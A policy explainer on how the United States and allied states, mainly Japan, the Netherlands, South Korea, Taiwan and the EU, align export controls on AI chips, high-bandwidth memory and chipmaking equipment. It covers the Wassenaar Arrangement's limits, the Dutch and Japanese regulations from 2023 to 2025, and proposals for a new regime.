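# How allied and partner states in Asia and Europe align their export controls on advanced chips and AI hardware

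## What do export controls on advanced chips restrict, and why does one country need the others?

An export control requires a government licence to sell or transfer certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Most cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), the specialised memory those processors need, and the machines that make both. Companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply much of this hardware, so the US government can achieve only part of its aim by restricting its own exporters. It has therefore asked other governments to adopt similar rules.

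An exporter that needs a licence may still be allowed to sell. It tells licensing officials what it wants to sell, to whom and for what purpose, and they approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the exporter shows a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they have more discretion. In January 2026, US officials moved sales to China of the H200, a powerful AI processor from the American firm Nvidia, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. These sales still needed a licence, but by May officials had reportedly approved sales to ten Chinese firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026). Two governments can likewise require a licence for the same machine but allow very different quantities to be exported.

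### Four kinds of control

A list-based control applies to any item whose technical specifications match an entry on a published list. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces dual-use controls, added high-performance AI chips to its Commerce Control List. Since then, exporting a chip above the performance threshold to China has required a licence, whoever the buyer is.

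An end-user control restricts exports to particular recipients. The main American instrument is the Entity List, a register of companies, institutions and people that includes the Chinese technology group Huawei. The list covers only the parties it names. The Congressional Research Service notes that CXMT, which leads China's effort to make advanced AI memory, is not on the list and can still buy US chipmaking equipment.

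An end-use control, often called a catch-all, applies to unlisted items because of what the buyer will do with them. The October 2022 rules required a licence for items going to any Chinese factory that makes advanced-node chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) defines these as logic chips with three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or less, and flash storage with 128 layers or more. Before these rules, the United States had confined end-use controls to cases involving weapons of mass destruction, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS.

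A servicing control covers maintenance, repair, updates and spare parts for equipment already delivered. The Netherlands requires ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, to obtain licences before it services certain machines in China or sends parts and software updates for them. Chipmaking machines need regular upkeep, so this kind of control affects even equipment that customers bought before the rules changed. CSIS uses a wider category, "services controls", which also includes the US rule against Americans helping advanced Chinese chip factories, even where no American goods are involved.

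### Who makes what

American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most AI processors, using software that is also largely American. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) then fabricates Nvidia's processors in Taiwan. Its factories depend on machines from several countries. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States make equipment that deposits thin films on silicon wafers, etches them and inspects the result. Tokyo Electron in Japan competes in deposition and etching, and leads the market in machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals. Other Japanese firms supply most of those chemicals.

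ASML makes most of the machines that print circuit patterns, and it is the only maker of the newest models, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. It relies on German suppliers, with Zeiss providing the optics and Trumpf the lasers that help generate the EUV light. The previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, uses 193-nanometre light and a film of water between lens and wafer. Nikon of Japan also makes DUV immersion machines but sells far fewer than ASML.

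Shorter wavelengths of light print finer lines, which let a designer fit more transistors into the same area and get more computing from the same power. A factory without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines can still make advanced chips by splitting one dense pattern into several sparser ones and printing each with deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines. Each extra pass takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, so the factory gets fewer working chips for its money. A control on EUV alone would raise the cost of Chinese advanced chips without stopping their production, so governments are now debating controls on DUV machines and on the etching and deposition tools that the extra passes require.

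High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of DRAM chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor. AI calculations move so much data that a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting. Nearly all AI data-centre processors use HBM, and Chinese-designed ones relied on imported HBM when the US government restricted its export in December 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

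Two South Korean companies dominate this market. SK Hynix held 50 per cent of it in the second quarter of 2026 and Samsung held 33 per cent, according to figures from the analyst firm Counterpoint Research reported by SamMobile (2026). In ordinary DRAM, the Chinese company CXMT held 10 per cent of the market in the same quarter, up from 4 per cent a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*.

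### How US rules reach goods made abroad

US export rules cover goods in the United States and American goods wherever they are. Two further tests extend the rules to some foreign-made products.

The de minimis threshold is the share of controlled American content above which a foreign-made item falls under US rules. It is 25 per cent of the item's value for most goods going to China and 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries. A $20 million Japanese machine with $4 million of controlled American parts has a share of 20 per cent, so this test would not bring it under US rules if it were sold to China. For some chipmaking equipment the threshold is zero, and a single American chip is enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* also sets a zero threshold for certain lithography machines meant for advanced-node production, but lifts it where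 the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list.

The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) concerns how a product came to exist. It is really a family of rules, and an exporter outside the United States works through them roughly as follows:

1. Did the maker produce the item directly from specified US technology or software, or in a plant where a major piece of equipment itself derives from such technology? For chipmaking equipment there has been a further possibility since December 2024: does the machine contain a chip that came from such a plant?
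2. Do the item, its destination and its buyer match one of the combinations that the rules cover, such as a listed type of etching machine bound for a named Chinese chipmaker?
3. If both answers are yes, the item falls under US jurisdiction. Does this particular sale then need a licence, or does an exemption apply?

The first test is easy to meet. American tools are so common in chip factories that Bureau of Industry and Security officials presume any chip has passed through at least one of them, and almost every modern machine contains chips. CSIS concludes that the 2024 version treats effectively all the world's chips as American in origin. The third step exempts much of what the first test covers. Under the 2024 rules, exports are generally exempt if they come from listed countries that belong to the multilateral control regimes and have the legal power to control the same equipment themselves.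 The US government thus claimed broad authority but left part of it unused, and it can threaten allies with using the rest.

### The US rules from 2022 to January 2025

US officials issued the main rules in four rounds, and each later round partly addressed workarounds to the previous one. For example, after the 2022 rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 processors, the company slowed the connections between chips and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. The 2023 rules, which were based on a chip's total processing performance and its performance per unit of area, covered those versions too.

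| Date | Main additions |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips, for certain chipmaking equipment, and for items going to Chinese advanced-node factories; limits on help from Americans |
| October 2023 | New performance measures for AI chips; more equipment; more destinations, to hinder diversion (onward shipment to a forbidden buyer or country); zero de minimis threshold for some lithography machines |
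| December 2024 | HBM; two new FDPRs for chipmaking equipment; 140 additions to the Entity List |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing of advanced AI chips, with 18 partner countries exempt (the AI Diffusion Rule); extra checks for chip factories and packaging firms |

The AI Diffusion Rule never came into operation. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. At the same time, BIS brought in narrower licence requirements for five countries where it saw a high risk of diversion.

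The stated reason for all four rounds is military. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning and logistics, and to commit human rights abuses. In the 2024 rule, the bureau added that large AI models could sort battlefield information quickly, make cyberweapons and biological weapons easier to develop, and help the authorities track minorities and dissidents. It also cited China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian research is meant to serve the armed forces. On that view, chips sold to a civilian firm could still help the military.

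American officials have also said they want to preserve their country's technological lead over China. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in December 2023 that America was a couple of years ahead of China in AI and chip design, and added, "No way are we going to let them catch up." An allied government can accept the military case for the controls and still doubt that its companies should give up sales to protect an American lead.

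### The coordination problem

An export control works only if the buyer cannot get an equivalent product elsewhere. After the October 2022 rules, a US official told Reuters that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

As an illustration, suppose that Chinese chipmakers buy 100 etching machines a year at $5 million each. A firm in country A sells them 50 and a firm in country B sells them the other 50, so each earns $250 million. The machines are equally good, either firm could build all 100, and nobody in China can make one. Suppose also that each government would consider it worth $300 million a year to keep all such machines out of China. Compared with unrestricted sales, the results are:

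| Policy | Machines reaching China | Net result for A | Net result for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sell | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A stops sales | 100 | −$250 million | +$250 million |
| Only B stops sales | 100 | +$250 million | −$250 million |
| Both stop sales | 0 | +$50 million | +$50 million |

Both countries do better under a joint ban than under free sales. But once A stops selling, B gains $250 million by continuing to sell and only $50 million by joining the ban. A's withdrawal raises B's cost of joining, because B's firm now has $500 million of Chinese business to lose instead of $250 million. If A expects this, it has little reason to go first.

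A joint control is only as strict as the least strict member able to supply the machines, even if that member limits its sales. If A bans all sales but B licenses 40 machines a year, those 40 still reach China.

How much one country needs the others depends on how many capable suppliers a product has. EUV machines have only one, so the Dutch government can control their export alone. South Korea's position in HBM is nearly as strong. Cooperation matters most for etching and deposition equipment, because American and Japanese firms sell competing machines. Even then, a control imposed by one country can delay a chipmaker by a year or two, since the chipmaker has to adjust its production process to a new supplier's machines and the supplier may need that long to expand. Joint controls also have limits, because Chinese toolmakers will not take part, and China's government has required chipmakers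 that build or expand factories to buy at least half their equipment from domestic firms.

Governments can give others a reason to join export controls by compensating those that join or penalising those that stay out. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States must compensate allies if it wants cooperation to last, because the controls affect their economies unevenly. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary regime from 1996 in which member states agree on control lists, offers little help here because it needs consensus and Russia is a member.

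Direct US exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $2.3 billion in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. China's total imports of this equipment rose from $34.7 billion in 2022 to $50.4 billion in 2025, with increases from Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, Singapore and Malaysia, among others. Some of that growth may be foreign firms taking business that American firms gave up, but the figures don't prove it. The US export figures leave out sales to China through third countries, and much of the equipment China bought may have been of kinds that no government restricts.

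## Why does the Wassenaar Arrangement not cover these goods, and what powers do allies have without it?

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the main international regime for dual-use goods, and most allied governments base their own control lists on it. The chipmaking equipment on its list includes lithography machines that use light with a wavelength below 193 nanometres, which covers every EUV machine, and machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or smaller. To estimate the smallest feature, officials multiply the wavelength by 0.35 and divide by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens collects. A modern DUV immersion machine uses 193-nanometre light and has an aperture of 1.35, so the result is 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres. The machine falls outside the control, even though a factory can use it to make much finer chips in several passes.

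Allen and Goldston (2025) point out in their CSIS survey, *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, that American chip controls have focused on items outside the multilateral lists. Wassenaar's members have not added these items to its lists, largely because of how governments designed the arrangement after the Cold War.

### CoCom and the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

During the Cold War, the United States and 16 allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. They had no binding treaty, but they agreed on lists of arms and dual-use goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, reviewed the lists periodically and enforced them under their own laws. A member normally needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item as an exception, so any one government could block the sale.

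The US Congress backed the committee with the Battle Act of 1951. Under the act, a country that let controlled goods through to the Soviet bloc could lose all American military, economic and financial assistance, according to the Just Security article *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*. Many Western European governments still depended on that aid.

CoCom had no inspectors of its own. The consequences became public in 1987, when it emerged that Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker, had supplied the Soviet Union with nine-axis milling machines and software for making submarine propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, had supplied the computer controls. Precisely milled propellers make less noise, so the sale threatened NATO's ability to track Soviet submarines. CoCom's rules already prohibited the sale, but the exporters had described the machines to licensing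 officials as simpler models, and nobody checked well enough to find out.

In 1988 Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. The common control list had been of little use while a member's own officials could not tell what was leaving the country. Under pressure from the United States and other allies, the Japanese government substantially amended its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act and set up a non-governmental centre, CISTEC, to support the control system. Allen and Goldston trace Japan's present system to these reforms, and the same act is the basis for its controls on chipmaking equipment.

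### How Wassenaar adds an item

CoCom's members began negotiating its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in November 1993 and reached agreement in December 1995. By then, governments wanted to ease Russia's access to the world high-technology market, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit. Russia became a member. Under its founding text, the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", which rules out a list aimed at China. Members also gave up the power to veto one another's sales. Each government now decides its own licence applications, so a listed item can still go to China if the exporting country approves.

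To add an item, a member proposes it, technical experts from member states work on the wording, and the annual plenary meeting adopts it if no member objects. Each government then has to change its national rules. Allen and Goldston estimate that the process can take up to three years even under favourable circumstances. By contrast, American officials issued four major rounds of chip controls in the 27 months from October 2022 to January 2025.

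Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian vetoes have stopped members from adding controls on several emerging technologies. At the December 2025 plenary, members still updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and dropped controls on some temperature sensors they no longer considered militarily significant. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions no new controls on chips or chipmaking equipment. The chair scheduled the next plenary for December 2026.

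Russia has also held up new members. Montenegro complained in a government document that Russia was obstructing its admission even though Montenegro had met all the conditions, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). Members take all decisions by consensus, so expelling Russia would also be difficult. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) reported that American and European officials discussed in January 2024 whether to exclude Russia or carry on without it.

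Even without Russia, 41 governments would have to agree, among them India, Turkey, Hungary and South Africa. The rule against targeting a state would still apply. Several places that matter to the chip trade, including Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf states, are not members.

### "Wassenaar minus one" and the American reward for joining

Many governments have instead adopted the blocked controls themselves. Under this informal practice, known as "Wassenaar minus one", like-minded states agree on a technical description of an item, and each adds the item to its national control list. The Netherlands, Spain, France, Germany and Italy introduced national controls in the two years before March 2025. The EU has since moved part of this practice to its common list. The November 2025 update included items that lacked unanimous support in the regimes but that EU members had endorsed, according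 to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025).

In September 2024, the United States placed new controls on quantum computers, some chipmaking tools, technology for the newest transistor designs and certain metal-printing equipment. The same rule gave other countries a reason to adopt similar controls. It created a licence exception, Implemented Export Controls, that lets exporters send these items without a licence to countries with equivalent national controls, according to *New export controls on advanced technologies*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

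Eligibility goes item by item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), in the version of 2 December 2024, names 14 countries besides the United States:

- Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand
- Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Slovenia, Spain and the United Kingdom

Britain, Italy, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands qualified for every entry. Japan qualified for only some, including certain dry-etching machines but not the masks used in EUV lithography. South Korea and Taiwan did not appear in the table. Adopting a control can lead directly to qualification. Japan restricted scanning electron microscopes and a new transistor technology in September 2024, and American officials added it to the corresponding entries on 17 September.

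The exception is a modest reward, because it only removes a burden that the same American rule created. It makes trade easier among the participating countries but does not help a Dutch or Japanese firm that wants to sell to China. Whether those sales are free from American jurisdiction depends on the separate country exemption in the December 2024 Foreign Direct Product Rules. South Korea did not get that exemption, because American officials decided it lacked equivalent controls.

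An advantage of aligning rules through "Wassenaar minus one" is that no outsider can block it. But each government chooses which items to adopt and when, and the practice does not oblige it to refuse a licence. An exporter can therefore face different start dates, item descriptions and licensing policies in neighbouring countries.

### What allied laws permit

Allen and Goldston compared the allies' legal powers in March 2025. Their comparison follows, with the main later changes in the EU and Taiwan added. "Services" here means help from a country's citizens or firms that involves no controlled goods, and WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction.

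| | List-based controls outside the regimes | End-user controls | End-use controls on unlisted items | Services controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Limited: since November 2025, items that member states have committed to control within Wassenaar | None; sanctions only | WMD, some military uses, cyber-surveillance | WMD, some military uses |
| Netherlands | Yes, by national measure | None; sanctions only | As EU | As EU |
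| Germany | Yes, by national measure | None; sanctions only | As EU | As EU |
| Japan | Yes | Yes, for WMD and some military risks | WMD, some military uses | WMD |
| South Korea | Yes since August 2024, where a group of countries controls the item | Yes, based on UN sanctions | WMD, some military uses | WMD |
| Taiwan | Yes, including 12 categories of chipmaking equipment restricted for China | Yes; Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC listed since June 2025 | WMD | None in export control law; other laws restrict some help |

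All the national governments can add chips and chipmaking machines to their control lists. They have much less power to restrict a particular buyer, and EU sanctions on a Chinese company would need unanimity among member states. German officials told Allen and Goldston that they, too, would need sanctions to single out a country. Dutch policy is formally "country-neutral", but licensing officials consider the destination and the buyer in each case. Officials can therefore refuse exports to China under a neutral law, though outsiders have more trouble seeing how strict the controls are.

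No ally surveyed had a meaningful equivalent to the Foreign Direct Product Rule. The lack of one weakened Japan's controls in its dispute with South Korea. In July 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of several chemicals used in chipmaking. A World Bank analysis later found that Japanese firms moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea, where the requirement didn't apply. A toolmaker can't relocate a complex assembly line as easily, but a control that covers only exports from its home country still gives it a reason to move production abroad.

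Whether allies can restrict services depends more on how they interpret their laws. The American rule treats help for advanced chip production in China as possible support for weapons of mass destruction. EU and Japanese law also covers help with such weapons, but officials there have not interpreted it to cover chip factories. Allen and Goldston regard this as a political choice. Allied officials told them that, after the invasion of Ukraine, their governments restricted trade with Russia under existing powers that they had previously considered insufficient. Advocates of stricter controls can cite this precedent, but a company could still argue in court that repairing a machine in a commercial memory factory has nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction.

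### Do the Netherlands and Japan need Wassenaar's permission?

CSIS has published conflicting answers on whether both countries can control items outside the regimes. Allen and Goldston conclude that they can, but *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a 2026 article by Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter, asserts that neither government can unilaterally control items that Wassenaar does not cover.

The statutes support Allen and Goldston. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation allows a member state to require a licence for an unlisted item for reasons of public security or human rights. Article 4 of the Dutch Strategic Goods Decree refers to that power, and the Dutch government cited Article 9 when it restricted additional chipmaking equipment in 2023. In Japan, Article 48 of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act covers exports that officials consider an obstacle to "the maintenance of international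 peace and security". The Japanese government used it, also in 2023, to control 23 types of equipment that were on no multilateral list. Neither the EU nor the Japanese provision requires an item to be on a Wassenaar list, and Wassenaar does not forbid members to control unlisted items.

Benson and Linafelter also write that joining a formal regime for DUV equipment would require extensive work by legislators in both countries. Their point is stronger if limited to a binding international commitment or a new power to blacklist Chinese companies, either of which may well require that work. Adding another machine to a list does not require it, and the two governments have already done so several times.

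Until August 2024, Article 19 of South Korea's Foreign Trade Act tied the country's control list to the international regimes. Legislators then added the words "or the equivalent multilateral export control cooperation". This may let the trade ministry list items that only a smaller group of countries has agreed to control. It is less clear that the ministry could act without any partners.

### Proposals for a "CoCom 2.0"

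Some American analysts want a new regime for chips alongside Wassenaar. Just Security proposes that the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan start with controls on chipmaking equipment and later extend them to the rest of the supply chain. These six, whose companies make the relevant products, could update a control list faster than Wassenaar's 42 members, most of which don't produce them. The group would also include Taiwan, which is not a Wassenaar member. In late April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the STRIDE Act, a bill that would require the State Department to seek shared objectives with allies.

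Supporters expect common rules to benefit companies, since American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would face the same restrictions. Just Security also argues that harmonised national controls would make the Foreign Direct Product Rule unnecessary. Chinese regulations issued in April 2026 let the authorities bar firms from obeying foreign rules that China considers improperly extraterritorial. The article argues that China would lose its grounds for using those regulations if a Dutch company were following Dutch law.

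That might remove one legal conflict, but it would not protect the allies from retaliation. When Japan proposed further national controls in January 2025, China's commerce ministry said it reserved the right to take "necessary measures". Members of the original CoCom also sold relatively little to the bloc they restricted, whereas China is one of the largest markets for the companies concerned.

Benson and Linafelter criticize the MATCH Act, the US bill to force alignment, but some of their criticism also applies to a voluntary regime. They say the Bureau of Industry and Security has lost many of its experienced negotiators, restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings and reduced staff contact with foreign governments. A regime whose main advantage is speed would need those negotiators every few months. They add that the US president's comments about Japan and repeated threats to invade a NATO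 ally have left little political support in Japan or the Netherlands for closer cooperation with Washington.

Members of a new regime would also have to agree on who approves exceptions. If the regime had already covered AI processors and restored CoCom's rule of unanimous consent, any partner could have blocked the H200 sales to China that American officials moved to case-by-case review in January 2026. An American administration may be unwilling to accept that. Without such a rule, each member would still decide its own licences, as under Wassenaar. Just Security calls for common licensing standards but does not propose a veto.

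## What did Japan and the Netherlands agree to in 2023, and what have they put into law since?

In late January 2023, news organisations reported that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. The three governments have not published a text, so outsiders have to infer what each of them promised from press reports, cautious statements by ministers, and the rules that Japan and the Netherlands adopted afterwards.

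US officials wanted Japan and the Netherlands to control exports of machines that no American company makes, and to stop their firms from taking over the Chinese sales that American firms had just lost, according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*.

The Japanese government did not at first acknowledge an agreement. On 14 February 2023, a journalist asked Yasutoshi Nishimura, the minister of economy, trade and industry, whether joining the restrictions would damage an industry that had made 33 per cent of its sales in China in fiscal 2021. Nishimura replied that Japan had not decided on any stricter equipment controls. His ministry (METI), which issues Japan's export licences, published the transcript as *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). On 31 March, Nishimura announced controls on 23 types of equipment and said they were neither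 coordinated with the United States nor a ban. But the Taipei Times (2023) reported that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed in principle to join the American effort after months of lobbying.

The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, wrote to parliament on 8 March about new controls on DUV machines without mentioning the United States, Japan or China. CSIS suggests that the Dutch and Japanese governments kept quiet to make Chinese retaliation less likely.

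Nishimura also explained that the government had consulted allies and like-minded states and considered other countries' latest controls, according to *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a summary of the draft rule by the Japanese trade specialists at CISTEC. CISTEC's formal comments, *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見* (2023), welcomed the draft as a first step towards a framework of a few countries that hold the technology, which a government advisory council had recommended in 2021. However, the centre was somewhat puzzled by the gap between that recommendation and the ministry's explanation.

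### The Dutch regulation of September 2023

Since 1 September 2023, companies have needed a licence from the Dutch trade minister to export certain chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands. The *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023) defines export as taking goods out of the EU's customs territory, so ASML can ship a machine to a factory in Germany or Ireland without a licence.

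The main entry covers machines that print circuit patterns with light of 193 nanometres or longer and meet two conditions:

- a smallest printable feature of 45 nanometres or less
- a "dedicated chuck overlay" of 1.50 nanometres or less

Dutch officials calculate the smallest feature using the Wassenaar formula, but with a factor of 0.25 instead of 0.35. This gives about 36 nanometres for a modern immersion machine, rather than 50. A "dry" machine, which has air between lens and wafer, can't have an aperture above 1, so its result never falls below 48 nanometres. The Dutch limit of 45 nanometres therefore separates immersion machines from dry ones.

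Overlay measures how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern with one it has already printed on the wafer. It matters most when a factory splits a dense pattern into several exposures, because the exposures have to line up. Van Gerven reported in *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* that, under the 1.50-nanometre overlay limit, ASML needed Dutch export licences for its NXT:2000i and later immersion models. EUV machines already needed a licence.

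The regulation also covers several machines that deposit thin films. Some deposit metals one atomic layer at a time to set the voltage at which a transistor switches. Others grow crystalline silicon at 685°C or below, or fill gaps narrower than 25 nanometres with insulating material without leaving voids. These entries affected a second Dutch company, ASM International. The list also includes pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off EUV masks, and specially designed parts, software and technical know-how.

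An exporter applies to Dutch customs for a licence and names the final destination, the recipient and the end user. Officials can ask for the sales contract and a statement of what the buyer will do with the machine. The minister can attach conditions to the licence, and can withdraw it if the exporter gave false information or if foreign and security policy requires it. Companies can also file a trial application, according to a form from the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority. The government expected 24 applications when the rule began and about 20 a year after that.

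The regulation contains no presumption of denial, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls the measure "country-neutral". But Van Gerven wrote that it was no secret that officials would probably refuse applications for Chinese customers.

In the explanatory note, the minister justified the controls by saying that advanced chips could contribute to weapons systems, including weapons of mass destruction. Schreinemacher's March letter had also listed avoiding unwanted long-term dependencies and preserving Dutch technological leadership as aims. The Dutch government thus shared part of the American interest in staying ahead, but it wanted to protect Dutch leadership.

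### How one ASML machine moved from American to Dutch licensing

ASML's NXT:1980i is an immersion machine from the generation before the NXT:2000i. Its overlay is about 1.6 nanometres, just outside the range covered by the Dutch controls of 2023. Chinese factories could use it to make advanced chips with multiple exposures, and ASML could at first ship it to them without a licence from either government.

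American officials closed that gap in October 2023 by setting the de minimis threshold at zero for immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, if the machines were meant for advanced-node production. Any US content was then enough to bring the NXT:1980i under US rules for that use. ASML, which builds the machine in the Netherlands, now needed permission from the US Bureau of Industry and Security to deliver it to an advanced Chinese factory.

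The Dutch government added the same range of machines to its own control list on 7 September 2024, through Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024). American officials lift the zero threshold when the exporting country controls the machine itself, so the listing gave licensing decisions to the Dutch government. ASML announced that it would apply there, rather than to the American government, for licences to export the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

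In public, the new trade minister, Reinette Klever, gave only security reasons. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) quotes her as saying that technological advances had increased the risks of exporting this equipment. The explanatory note doesn't mention the American rule.

The Dutch government probably had a second motive. Under the American rule, officials in Washington decided which Chinese customers a Dutch company could supply with Dutch machines, and they could tighten or loosen the rule without Dutch consent. With its own licence requirement, the Dutch government could decide this itself, and ASML would deal with one authority. Klever came close to this argument when announcing the next extension in January 2025, saying "it is important to maintain control over who gains possession of what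 technology".

The Dutch requirement is broader than the American one it replaced. It applies to every destination outside the EU and to every factory, including those that make only older chips. Officials still expected only nine licence applications at the start and five a year afterwards. One licence can cover several machines for the same customer, so these figures don't show how many machines they expected ASML to export.

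### Inspection tools and the move to the EU list

The next extension took effect on 1 April 2025. Until then, the Dutch regulation had dealt with printing patterns and depositing films. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) added machines that tell a factory whether those steps have worked:

- Defect inspection: systems for wafers of 300 millimetres or more that can find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller, if they use one of several specified light or electron-beam technologies.
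- Alignment measurement: systems accurate to 0.5 nanometres or better, if their makers designed them to be built into the equipment that coats and develops wafers, or if they can switch wavelength and take a measurement within 25 milliseconds.

A factory without good inspection equipment can still print advanced patterns, but takes longer to find out why its chips fail. The extension also covered seven more types of deposition machine, two types of cleaning machine, and software that calculates how to adjust the patterns on DUV masks. Exporters need a licence even for equipment that lets a listed immersion machine process 1 per cent more wafers an hour.

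As before, the Dutch government said the measure requires a licence for exports to all destinations outside the EU, and that it would decide on each application. The government's *Klever* stresses that the measure covers only a very limited number of goods and technologies.

On 15 November 2025, an update to the EU's common control list incorporated part of the Dutch list, including the newest immersion machines, EUV pellicles and three types of deposition equipment. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) removed these entries from the national regulation, and customs officials converted existing licences. Immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, such as the NXT:1980i, remained under Dutch law alone, as did the machines and software added in April 2025. This version of the regulation appears to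 still be in force in early December 2026.

### Japan's 23 types of equipment

Japan's first new controls took effect on 23 July 2023, nearly six weeks before the Dutch ones. They covered far more steps in chipmaking, because Japanese companies make a wider range of machines. Baker McKenzie's *Japanese Government Imposes Additional Controls on Semiconductor Related Items* (2023) breaks the 23 types down as follows:

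| Step | Types | What the machines do |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 | Add thin films to the wafer |
| Lithography | 4 | Print patterns, or help produce the masks for printing |
| Etching | 3 | Remove material to form the pattern |
| Cleaning | 3 | Remove residues and oxides between steps |
| Annealing | 1 | Heat the wafer to change its material properties |
| Inspection | 1 | Look for defects |

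The Taipei Times put the number of affected Japanese firms at about ten, including Tokyo Electron. CSIS also names Nikon, Screen Holdings and Advantest.

Japan's controls on immersion lithography were at first stricter than the Netherlands'. Both countries used the same formula and 45-nanometre limit, but Japan set no overlay condition. Nikon therefore needed a Japanese licence to export older immersion machines, while ASML could export comparable models without a Dutch one.

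The two governments closed this difference in September 2024. On 7 September, the Dutch government extended its control to machines with an overlay of up to 2.40 nanometres. On 8 September, the Japanese government limited its control to machines with an overlay at or below 2.4 nanometres, which freed less precise models from the control. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024) says that the ministry revised its thresholds to secure a "level playing field" in view of other countries' controls. Coordination with the Netherlands and the United States loosened some restrictions on Japanese toolmakers as well as adding new ones.

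### Japan's additions of May 2025

The Japanese government announced its next large set of additions on 31 January 2025, and they took effect on 28 May. Newspapers wrote of "21 items", but the number does not appear in METI's documents, as Hamamoto (2026), in *Japan's 2025 Advanced Semiconductor Export Control Amendment and All-Destination Licensing*, points out. Hamamoto, who works for a company that sells export-control software, compared the old and new ordinances and found additions in most parts of the chipmaking process:

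- **Manufacturing:** more etching, deposition, annealing and cleaning machines; machines that implant ions using plasma; equipment used in or with DUV immersion machines; and imprint machines, which press a pattern into the wafer's coating
- **Inspection:** systems that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on wafers of at least 300 millimetres, and systems that measure a wafer's shape before printing
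- **Design:** software for combining several chips in one package, for splitting patterns between exposures, and for calculating DUV mask patterns
- **Finished chips:** some processors for advanced computing, and computers that contain them

The last group extends Japan's controls from the machines that make AI chips to some of the chips themselves. A processor falls under the new entry if it has a total processing performance score of at least 6,000 and exchanges at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, among other conditions. The score is the chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs nearly 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores close to 16,000. Its connections run at about 900 gigabytes a second, also above the threshold.

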